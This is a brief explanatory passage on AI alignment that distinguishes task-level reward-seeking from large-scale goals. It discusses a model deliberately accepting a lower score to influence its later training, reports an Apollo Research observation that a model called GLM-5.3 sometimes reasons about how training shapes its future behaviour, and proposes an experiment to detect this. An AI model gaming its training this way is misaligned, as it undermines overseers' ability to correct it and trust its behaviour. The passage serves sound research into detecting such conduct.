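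Reward-seeking is also very different from having the large-scale goals that make survival and resources valuable. A model that seeks a high score on its current task has nothing left to pursue once the task is graded. It would be more worrying if the model accepted a lower score now to influence its later training, since it would have to care about something beyond the task. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that one model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour, though this doesn't show that it acts on such thoughts. To test whether a model does, researchers could tell one copy that training will continue and another that training is about to end, then compare their behaviour.
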